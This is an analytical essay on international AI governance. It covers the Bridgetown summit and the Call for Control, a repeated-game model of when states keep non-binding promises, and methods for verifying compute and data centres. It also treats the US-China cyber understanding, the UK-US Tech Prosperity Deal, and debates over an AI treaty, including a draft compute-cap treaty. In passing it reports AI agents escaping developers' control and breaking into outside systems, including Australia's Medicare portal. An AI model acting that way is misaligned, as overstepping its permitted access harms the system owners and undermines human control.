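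The United Nations and Barbados then held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Guterres urged UN members to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year. He said it should include, among other things, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models.

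The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, was more modest. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes it mainly as an appeal for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to his one-year target.

### Whether declarations replace action

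Critics say governments sign declarations instead of doing something harder. Three days after the launch of the Call, Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk. He welcomed the calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but said the situation was so urgent that it required practical solutions.

Considerable evidence supports this criticism. Governments promised in 2024 to work on thresholds, but the thresholds they referred to in 2026 were still undefined. In the nine weeks from the Call for Control to the Bridgetown summit, leaders asked three times for common testing standards and better sharing of incidents, without naming an office to receive the reports. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, yet three years later its institute still cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The declaration clearly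 did not produce a British law, though nobody can show that it delayed one.

Defenders of the declarations can reply that several working institutions came out of the same summits. The International AI Safety Report began at Bletchley, and the Network grew from a statement of intent that leaders signed in Seoul. The companies' commitments have also partly become law. California now requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a similar commitment.

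The summits were only partly responsible for this. Britain created AISI out of an existing taskforce and announced it a week before the Bletchley summit. Anthropic had published its first safety framework eight months before Seoul, and the EU had been negotiating its AI Act since 2021. The summits probably helped most by setting deadlines and getting other companies to copy the first few. It was also easier for California's legislators to require a document that the largest developers had already promised to write.

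Declarations have worked best when they gave a specific person or company a task and a deadline. Bengio had to deliver a report before the next summit, and each company had to publish its own framework. The thresholds also had a deadline, but 27 countries and the EU were jointly responsible for them. The Call for Control proposes an institution but sets no deadline for it and names no government to lead the work.

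According to Stanciuc, Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to broker a global AI agreement. The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as six signatories of the Call for Control: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Türkiye and the EU. Burnham would have to overcome Trump's opposition to global rules.

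## What makes governments keep promises no court enforces

If Burnham gets his global agreement, it will probably be another non-binding text, and its value will depend on whether governments follow it. Governments keep such promises more often than one might expect. SALT II, a 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, never came into force because the United States didn't ratify it, but both countries largely observed its main limits until 1986.

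### Reciprocity, reputation, habit and domestic law

Under reciprocity, each government keeps its promise because the other would otherwise stop keeping its own. Under SALT II, for example, the United States or the Soviet Union could have built more missiles, but the other would have seen the new silos by satellite and responded in kind. The US-China trade truce of 2026 is similar, since Washington can tighten its chip controls again and Beijing can cut off rare earths.

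Reciprocity fails when one side can't see what the other is doing or has nothing to withhold. It also works better for some promises about AI than for others. If China stopped testing its models for help with biological weapons, the United States would only add to the danger by dropping its own tests. A threat to stop sharing warnings or test methods is more credible, because most of the harm would fall on the other side.

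Governments also worry about their reputations, since one that breaks a promise may find it harder to get the next deal. After President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Iran spent much of the 2021–22 talks demanding a guarantee that no later president would do the same. President Biden's officials said they could not give one. Biden faced the consequences of Trump's decision, which is one reason reputation restrains leaders less than it restrains countries. Vague wording weakens that restraint further, because nobody can show that a government has failed to "explore" an international institution. A country whose partners have few alternatives, like the United States in frontier AI, can also break a promise and still find partners for the next deal.

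Officials' working habits can keep cooperation going when leaders lose interest. Once two agencies have trained staff, shared software and established contacts, carrying on is easier than stopping. But this works only as long as leaders don't intervene. AISI had tested American models for years when a White House request interrupted its early access for 17 days.

Finally, a government can turn its promise into domestic law. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks must hold. The standards have no legal force, but members write them into their own banking rules, and the committee publishes a record of who has done so. Despite this public record, the United States, Britain and the EU missed the agreed start date of January 2023 for the latest standards.

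California and the EU have put parts of the companies' Seoul commitments into law. These laws bind developers much more than governments. California can sue a company for failing to publish a safety framework, but that does not help Britain if the US government withholds a model. Later legislatures can also repeal these laws, and a president can revoke an executive order in a day.

Between rivals, reciprocity probably matters most. American and Chinese officials have few shared habits to rely on, and neither government can count on the other's courts. How well reciprocity works depends on the chance of catching a cheat, and a simple model gives the minimum chance required.

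### A repeated game between two states

Suppose two states promise not to train models above a certain size without outside tests. In each round, a state can keep the promise or secretly break it. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. A state that cheats alone gets 5, and if both cheat, each gets 1.

In a single round, a state does better by cheating, because it gets 5 instead of 3. The prospect of future rounds can make cooperation the better choice. Each state values the next round at a fraction d of the present one, so a payoff of 3 is worth 3d today if it comes in the next round and 3d² if it comes in the round after that. A government has a high d if it is patient and expects the relationship to last. In each round, the other side detects cheating with probability q. Once it does, cooperation ends for good and both states cheat from then on.

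A state that cheats once gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately. If the other side catches it, it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. In today's terms, that loss is worth

2d + 2d² + 2d³ + … = 2d / (1 − d)

The state suffers this loss only with probability q. Restraint therefore holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × 2d / (1 − d) ≥ 2

Dividing both sides by 2 and rearranging gives

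q ≥ (1 − d) / d

A state that plans to cheat until caught faces the same condition, because it makes the same choice again in every round.

| Value of the next round (d) | Detection rate needed (q) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

Two patient states can sustain the agreement even if they catch a cheat only one time in nine. If d, the weight they give to future benefits, is 0.6, they must catch two in three, and below 0.5 even certain detection is not enough. An agreement can therefore collapse even if monitoring gets no worse. If an election or a trade war convinces a government that the deal will end soon anyway, its d falls, and last year's detection rate may now be too low.

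The model leaves out the possibility that a cheat wins outright. A state that secretly trained a far more capable model might get so far ahead that its rival could no longer punish it. Suppose each round of cheating has a chance w of producing such a lead, after which the cheat gets 5 in every round whatever its rival does. The condition becomes

q ≥ [(1 − d) / d + w] / (1 − w)

When d is 0.9 and w is 0.1, the required detection rate roughly doubles, from 0.11 to 0.23. Once w exceeds about 0.44, no detection rate is high enough. A government that expects AI to bring decisive power soon may badly want an agreement, but its rival has good reason to doubt that the government would keep one.

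False alarms also make restraint harder to sustain. If there is a chance f in each round that a false alarm ends cooperation between two honest states, they have less future cooperation to lose, and the condition becomes

q ≥ (1 − d) / d + 2f

When d is 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required detection rate from 0.11 to 0.21. Even if neither state ever cheated, a false alarm would end their cooperation after 20 rounds on average. Real governments can ask for an explanation before they retaliate, or suspend cooperation for a while instead of ending it. That makes an agreement more likely to survive a mistake, but it also reduces the penalty for cheating.

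The model's other big simplification is treating each country as a single player, although private companies develop most frontier AI models. A company could keep the profits of a secret training run while its whole country suffered the consequences of a broken agreement. Its government might be honest and know nothing about the run. Even OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover that its own agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal. A government that promises restraint must therefore be able to check its own developers first, and American officials have no general power to make a company give them access to its models.

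### What governments can check today

Nobody knows the value of q for a promise about AI, but recent research gives some idea of which promises governments could check. This matters to diplomats because an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, says an ideal scheme would show each side that the other is following the rules while letting both keep their most important secrets. That is hard with AI because inspectors would need close access to the models and code that a rival would most like to steal.

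Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking what a state has declared and making sure it has declared everything. Checking declarations means confirming that a developer trained a model as it claimed and that the model has the required properties. Making sure they are complete means ruling out both secret work in known data centres and the existence of unknown ones.

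| What a government might want to know | Whether it can find out today |
|---|---|
| Does a published open-weight model have a dangerous ability? | Often, by testing it, though a failed test proves little |
| Does an unreleased model have one? | Only if the developer gives access |
| Has a rival built a very large data centre? | Usually, if the rival has not hidden it |
| What is a known data centre computing? | Not reliably without the operator's help and new equipment |
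| Has a rival hidden a smaller data centre? | Not reliably |
| Did a human really make a military decision? | Hardly ever from outside |

The last row covers the human-control promises that American and Chinese leaders made in Lima and reportedly in Shenzhen. The US-China incident channel would be somewhat easier to check, because a government that discovers an intrusion on its own will know it received no warning.

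#### Finding data centres and chips

Large data centres are the easiest thing to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite images reliably reveal facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a site needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. In a test the paper cites, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size.

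These sizes matter because some proposed limits are low. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed treaties or treaty-like schemes that would ban training runs above a fixed limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ computing operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A cluster of 1,000 could therefore reach the lowest limit in about a month, but would need about 80 years to reach the highest. Satellites would probably overlook the building that housed it. A higher limit is much easier to police, but it permits more powerful models. Better training methods will also make the models below any fixed limit more capable each year.

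The figure of 10,000 chips also applies only if the owner is not trying to hide the site. It comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is determined to conceal its work, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking AI chips instead of searching for the buildings that house them. Tracking is more promising because few companies can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all the most advanced ones, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip before anyone could hide it.

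Governments would still have to find the chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but could place only 15% in particular facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips may be unaccounted for. Even a small fraction of those would fill a large secret data centre.

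A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reports that engineers have demonstrated this method on H100s. The method could reveal that someone had smuggled a chip abroad. It can't show what the chip was computing or locate a chip that its owner has disconnected.

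#### Checking what a known data centre does

Inspectors at a known site would want to confirm what its chips were doing without reading the developer's data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device converts all traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the original data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

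Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there rerun the work and check that it matches what the operator declared. More checks make it more likely that inspectors will find a false record. With 3,200 checks, they would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand. In the repeated game, a q of 0.96 would be more than enough even at a d of 0.6. But a state would cheat wherever it was least likely to get caught, and this method would not find a second, secret data centre. It also works only if guards or cameras make sure that no other cable leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues have so far published only a design, which they think a small team of engineers could turn into a demonstration device within months.

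Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide separate evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, external network taps like Cankaya's, and external sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. States could use the human methods almost immediately, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that can threaten its own engineers. Governments will probably be able to evade the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

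All these methods also work best on large projects. Baker and colleagues deal with work that takes thousands of chips several months, but a researcher may discover a better training method using far fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how states could check limits on the research itself, and acknowledges that such work could also help evaders. Scher and Thiergart add that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI, which a cheating state could use to look for weaknesses in them.

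Progress will also require the United States and China to trust the same equipment. In November 2026, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which covers human oversight, technical proofs and monitoring of infrastructure. They call for research on tools that both countries would trust, and for tests involving the authorities and industry. If the Super Intelligence Dialogue took this up, the two governments could work on the tools before agreeing on any limits.

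### The 2015 understanding on commercial cyber theft

The best-documented parallel is a promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made at the White House on 25 September 2015. They agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the commercial advantage of its companies. The promise did not cover spying for national security. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, and set up regular ministerial talks with a hotline. The two leaders signed no treaty, and each government published its own account of the agreement.

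The United States maintained that it already did not steal secrets for its companies, so it gave up little by agreeing. China probably agreed mainly because Washington had been preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. If China had cheated, it would have faced those sanctions rather than American theft in return.

Outsiders had figures from before and after this promise, which is unusual for a promise of this kind. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and counted how many networks they were breaking into each month.

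| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | FireEye counts 60 intrusions; the security company Mandiant publicly links a Chinese army unit to years of commercial hacking |
| May 2014 | The United States charges five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies |
| Mid-2014 | FireEye's count starts to fall |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the understanding |
| May 2016 | FireEye counts fewer than 10 intrusions |
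| November 2018 | A senior NSA official says China is "well beyond the bounds" of the understanding |
| December 2018 | The United States charges two hackers it links to China's Ministry of State Security |

The count fell by more than 80%, but the decline began over a year before the promise, so several other explanations fit the timing better. The charges of May 2014 embarrassed Beijing by showing that American investigators could identify individual officers. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, and both efforts made it harder for military hackers to sell stolen secrets on the side. At the end of 2015 he put much of the army's cyber work under a new central command.

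Some of the fall may not have been real. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so a group that became stealthier would disappear from its figures even if it went on stealing. The company thought Chinese hackers had become more selective, and a senior American justice official agreed. CrowdStrike, a rival, reported attempted intrusions at seven American technology and drug companies within about three weeks of the announcement. The hackers whom the United States charged in December 2018 had allegedly run a campaign from 2014 onwards, throughout the supposed lull, against companies that manage other firms' computers. China denied the charges.

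The promise probably reinforced a decline that American pressure and Xi's reforms had already started. It was still useful to both governments. American officials gained an agreed standard to hold China to. G20 leaders, including Xi, accepted the same rule in November 2015, and the Trump administration and China reaffirmed the understanding in October 2017.

The breakdown is also hard to attribute to a single cause. Security companies were reporting more Chinese intrusions by 2018, the year the United States began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods. In terms of the repeated game, the trade war lowered d, because China could expect punishment whether or not it kept its word. But the alleged hacking had begun before the tariffs, and American officials cited technology theft as one reason for imposing them. The civilian Ministry of State Security had also taken over much of the hacking from the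 army, and its operators were harder to catch.

A promise about AI would start at a disadvantage, because a secret training run has no immediate victim who might notice it. In 2015, thousands of companies had their own reasons to search for intruders and paid specialists to identify them. The cyber promise also depended on motive, though. It allowed a government to steal a jet engine design to build a fighter, but not to help an airliner manufacturer. Governments could avoid that problem with AI by limiting something countable, such as the number of chips in a data centre that inspectors have not visited.

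### The Tech Prosperity Deal

The Technology Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States tests whether allies keep promises that no court enforces. The two governments signed the memorandum, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies announced investments of £31 billion alongside it.

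The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* disclaims any legally binding obligation and commits neither government to spend money. Under its short passage on frontier AI, CAISI and AISI are to work towards best practices for measuring AI models, improve their understanding of the most advanced ones and exchange staff. Either government can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless both agree on another date.

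Under Section III, the memorandum also takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the two countries' trade agreement of May 2025. The US government could therefore stop work without giving notice, and did so within three months. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports that officials confirmed the suspension in mid-December 2025, and that Britain attributed it to American demands for concessions in other areas of trade. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025), the Americans reportedly objected to Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and restrictions on food imports.

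Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, defended the decision. News Central TV's *UK Seeks Talks After US Halts Tech Deal* quotes him citing Section III and saying work would resume once Britain had made "substantial progress" on its trade commitments. British ministers said that the trade deal already let in more American beef without lowering food standards, and that they would not bargain away digital rules or taxes.

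The United States probably did not break its promise, because the text does not define "substantive progress" or name anyone to judge it. Better monitoring would have made no difference, since Washington announced what it was doing. Britain's problem was that it had little to withhold in return. As the weaker partner, it also had more to lose from a breakdown, so the United States could ask for more by threatening one. The repeated game leaves out this imbalance because it gives both states the same payoffs.

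When an MP asked about the deal in January 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, said the government looked forward to "resuming work" and avoided the word "suspended". Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026) records the exchange in its list of parliamentary questions. On 25 February the Financial Times reported that officials had tentatively restarted work, beginning with civil nuclear technology and a summit on fusion. Christy, covering the report for Reuters, could not immediately verify it.

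The governments had also planned to set up a ministerial working group within six months of the memorandum taking effect. Asked about its progress, Narayan said in April that the two sides were still discussing how to run the joint projects and when to deliver them. In June his department mentioned only continuing "ministerial-level discussions", according to UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced when the memorandum took effect, so nobody can show that the group is late.

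The United States kept pressing Britain over the tax, which takes 2% of what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. Washington says it discriminates against American firms. In August the Trump administration threatened a 100% tariff, warning that this was "not a bluff", and Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax, according to Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. Britain had refused to bargain over the tax in December, when only the technology deal was at stake. Tariffs would do far more damage than losing that deal, and the threat of them seems to have changed Britain's position.

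By late October, Kirkwood described the deal's revival as partial. Talks on the tax and online safety remained stalled, and companies had abandoned some of the promised investments.

AISI and CAISI seem to have been affected least. They published their joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026, while the ministerial group still had no announced members. They had been cooperating since before the deal, using people and software that both institutes already had. But when the White House asked American companies in September to keep new models from AISI, the memorandum did not help Britain, because it does not promise access to those models.

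## Whether a treaty would do better

If a treaty had guaranteed AISI access to American models, the White House's request of September 2026 could have put the United States in breach of international law. But the United States would probably never have signed such a treaty, though it did sign a memorandum that promised less. On most questions about frontier AI, governments face much the same choice between accepting a weak promise soon and holding out for a stronger one that may never come.

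### Why governments choose informal agreements

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, gives four reasons for avoiding a treaty. Governments may want to avoid a formal, visible pledge or the politics of ratification. They may also need a deal quickly and quietly, or want to be able to change or abandon it later. A treaty makes a promise more credible because the government stakes its country's reputation on it. Informal promises are "less visible and more equivocal", which is often why governments prefer informal agreements.

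Informal agreements can still deal with very important matters. Lipson's example is the end of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. A treaty would have taken months and needed the Senate's consent, and Kennedy could accept the part about Turkey only if it stayed secret.

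An informal promise can also suit a leader who dislikes the terms. In May 1982 President Reagan said that the unratified SALT II treaty "simply legitimizes an arms race", but later that month he promised that the United States would not undercut it. He did not make clear which parts he meant to observe. By 1985 each government was accusing the other of violations.

Scholars distinguish three features of an agreement that people often confuse: whether it is binding, how precise it is, and whether an outside body can interpret or enforce it. An agreement can have any of these without the others. The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding but leaves each party a lot of discretion, while the Basel Committee's banking standards are precise but not binding. Softer agreements are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty, and give governments room to learn about a problem that nobody yet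 understands well.

Treaties are usually harder to leave, since a party must often give notice and justify its decision. They can also give inspectors a legal right of entry and send disputes to a court or council. Such provisions make promises more believable, so Guzman, a legal scholar, finds it puzzling that governments so often leave them out. He argues that a government caught breaking its word loses reputation, but this loss does not pass to the other side the way damages do in a contract case. Tougher enforcement therefore means a loss for the parties as a group, and they accept it only if the extra compliance is worth more than that loss.

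Roger (2016) argues in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* that states may also choose an informal body because a formal one could not win domestic approval, and that power helps decide the outcome when states disagree about the form. The United States has the most leading frontier AI developers, and treaties have difficulty winning Senate approval there. Other governments may therefore have to accept an informal arrangement even if they would prefer something stronger.

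### Four views on an AI treaty

Some people think informal coordination is enough. Testing institutes are still working out what to measure, and a treaty could write today's definitions into law just before they go out of date. Treasury Secretary Bessent took this approach to the incident channel, saying it was nothing like a treaty. Scott and Stephan write in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* that outside enforcement may weaken the parties' own reasons to cooperate, as some studies of private contracts suggest. AISI and CAISI share methods because both benefit, and they might share less if every exchange carried a legal risk. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), a law journal article, leaves open whether governments should use international law for AI at all.

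This works well for agreements that both sides want to keep anyway, but it does much less to restrain a government that expects to gain by secretly training a stronger model.

A second view is that informal steps should lead to binding rules. The British government and the heads of two leading developers are close to this view, although none has set out a path to a treaty. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband, whose government plans to seek global standards through the G20, replied that the companies were admitting that "it cannot be left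 to them to prevent disaster from befalling the world".

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, want to draw on older regimes. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they point out that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

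Informal rules sometimes become law. Governments began using a voluntary consent procedure for trade in hazardous chemicals in 1989 and made it binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998. But *Hard v. Soft Law*, by Shaffer and Pollack, shows that binding and non-binding rules can also undermine each other. A government that dislikes a rule in one forum can promote a different one in another, and AI has many forums, including the UN, the G7, the G20 and the signatories of the Paris Call.

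The third group believes that only a treaty with verification can restrain a race. Miotti (2026) writes in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that "governments need to act now to prohibit superintelligence" and should not wait for another warning shot. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A developer may want everyone to stop but see no point in stopping alone. If only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If only the United States and China paused, another country might catch up within a couple of years.

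Legislators have begun to consider a ban on superintelligent AI, with bills in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Aguirre wants every country to act immediately through its own laws by licensing developers, making executives criminally liable and halting AI that improves itself. Countries would also bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. A government could do this without waiting for a treaty, but its threats would have little effect on a developer that didn't need its market.

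The fourth view is that national advantage comes first. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures. EconoTimes reported that Trump shares that opposition, though he acknowledged in Shenzhen that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management.

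The best argument for this position is that a treaty restrains only the side that complies. American courts, journalists and employees would probably expose a secret American project sooner than anyone exposed a Chinese one. A country in the lead can also find and fix flaws before its rivals exploit them, and has extra time to work on safety. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a treaty, concede that theirs would give up the American lead. However, China can use the same reasoning, and if both governments act on it, they will use up that extra time racing each other. American developers have also lost control of their own agents several times in 2026, and their lead over China did not prevent this.

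### China's proposed world body

China's position does not fit neatly into any of these four. In July 2025 it became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated international AI institution, according to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. The post cites the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. That autumn, Xi Jinping promoted the proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to Asian and Pacific leaders. He said it could set governance rules, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025). He also called AI a "public good for the international community", and Chinese state media named Shanghai as a possible headquarters, TechInformed reported.

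Xi has publicly argued only for a body that writes rules and spreads technology, which is very different from one that inspects laboratories. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and urged countries to promote open-source models. That policy would be hard to combine with a strict limit on capabilities, since nobody can recall a model's weights after release. China supports global governance more openly than the United States does, but it has not shown that it would accept the kind of treaty Miotti wants.

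### A draft treaty

People have been drafting AI treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The draft by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

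Their main limit is on the number of computing operations that go into training a model.

| Size of training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | A report in advance, approved techniques only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

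The upper limit is lower than the computing used to train some 2025 models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take around a week to perform 10²² operations. They would need almost two years to reach the prohibited level, so small groups of chips could stay unmonitored at fairly low risk. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the larger groups, and would need approval to move AI chips.

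An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would run the regime. Each could veto decisions by a technical body that would maintain the limits and coordinate inspections. A party that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

This procedure has a serious weakness because the Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the weakness by letting both powers collect their own intelligence and see everything the technical body receives. That would help them detect a secret site, but it would not give inspectors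 access to it.

If diplomacy and sanctions failed, the draft would allow "Protective Actions", including sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Other parties would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but this promise would not bind a country outside the treaty. The UN Charter generally forbids attacks on other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The draft relies on the self-defence exception, but many governments would probably reject that justification if the target were a data centre that had not yet caused harm.

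A government could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its larger groups of chips. Scher and colleagues include this condition because North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's programme, and it is unclear why a government determined to build superintelligence would give up its chips before leaving.

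The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which makes monitoring them conceivable. They acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but think it would be more dangerous for a private company to control superintelligence.

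They acknowledge other drawbacks, such as lost benefits from AI and possible leaks of secrets during inspections. They write that "there is not yet political will to implement this agreement", and propose starting with measures to build confidence and transparency. These first steps toward a strict treaty would look much like the informal coordination that already exists.

A limit on future training would also leave existing models in operation, including the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, after the proposal was published. Scher and colleagues warn that governments must act before dangerous models exist, because otherwise they would have to control the use of models as well as training. Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the proposed limit by mid-2025, before those agents were built.

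### What earlier agreements achieved

Five agreements give a rough idea of what binding force adds.

| Agreement | Binding | What it limits | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | No | Exports of larger missiles and their parts | Each member for itself | Hindered some programmes, but not those of North Korea and Iran |
| Basel capital accord, 1988 | No | How little capital a bank may hold | National supervisors | More than 100 countries adopted it, but it did not prevent the 2008 crisis |
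| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | All biological weapons | Nobody | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | Yes | Production and use of listed chemicals | National reports, a review committee and air measurements | Countries phased out about 99% of the listed chemicals |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors from each side until 2001 | The parties destroyed 2,692 missiles, but the treaty ended in 2019 |

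#### Banks and missiles

Central bankers set up the Basel Committee in 1974 after the failure of Herstatt, a West German bank, caused losses abroad. Its 1988 accord required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. The United States and Britain had agreed on a common standard in January 1987. Japan and others then had good reason to negotiate, because their banks did business in New York and London and did not want to face rules they had not helped to write.

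The Basel Committee's capital standards for banks are the best precedent for staying informal. They show that a few governments with important markets can create a standard that others follow without a treaty. Following the standard did not guarantee safety, since Lehman Brothers reported capital well above the minimum shortly before it collapsed in September 2008. But because the standards were informal, the committee could toughen them in 2010 without asking dozens of legislatures to ratify the change.

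The comparison with AI fails mainly because bank supervisors already had the power under domestic law to inspect a bank's books and punish it, so the committee only had to agree on what they should require. CAISI and AISI can't compel a developer to show them a model. Capital is also much easier to measure than a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, and a government gains no military advantage from letting its banks run short of capital.

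The Missile Technology Control Regime began in April 1987 as an understanding among the G7 countries and now has 35 members. They restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, as well as parts for those missiles. The regime made it harder for Argentina to develop its Condor II missile, which Argentina abandoned in the early 1990s under American pressure. China promised to follow the guidelines in 1992 but has never become a member. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat some slower drones more leniently, without waiting for the other members to agree.

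This is a useful precedent for controlling AI chips, which only a few countries can make and which have to physically cross borders, but a poor one for controlling AI models, because anyone can copy published weights over the internet. The regime also limits what members sell, not what they build for themselves, so it gives little guidance on how the United States and China could restrain each other.

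#### The ozone layer

The ozone regime is the favourite precedent of people who want to build towards binding rules. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research but set no limits on ozone-destroying chemicals. Two and a half years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main ones by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

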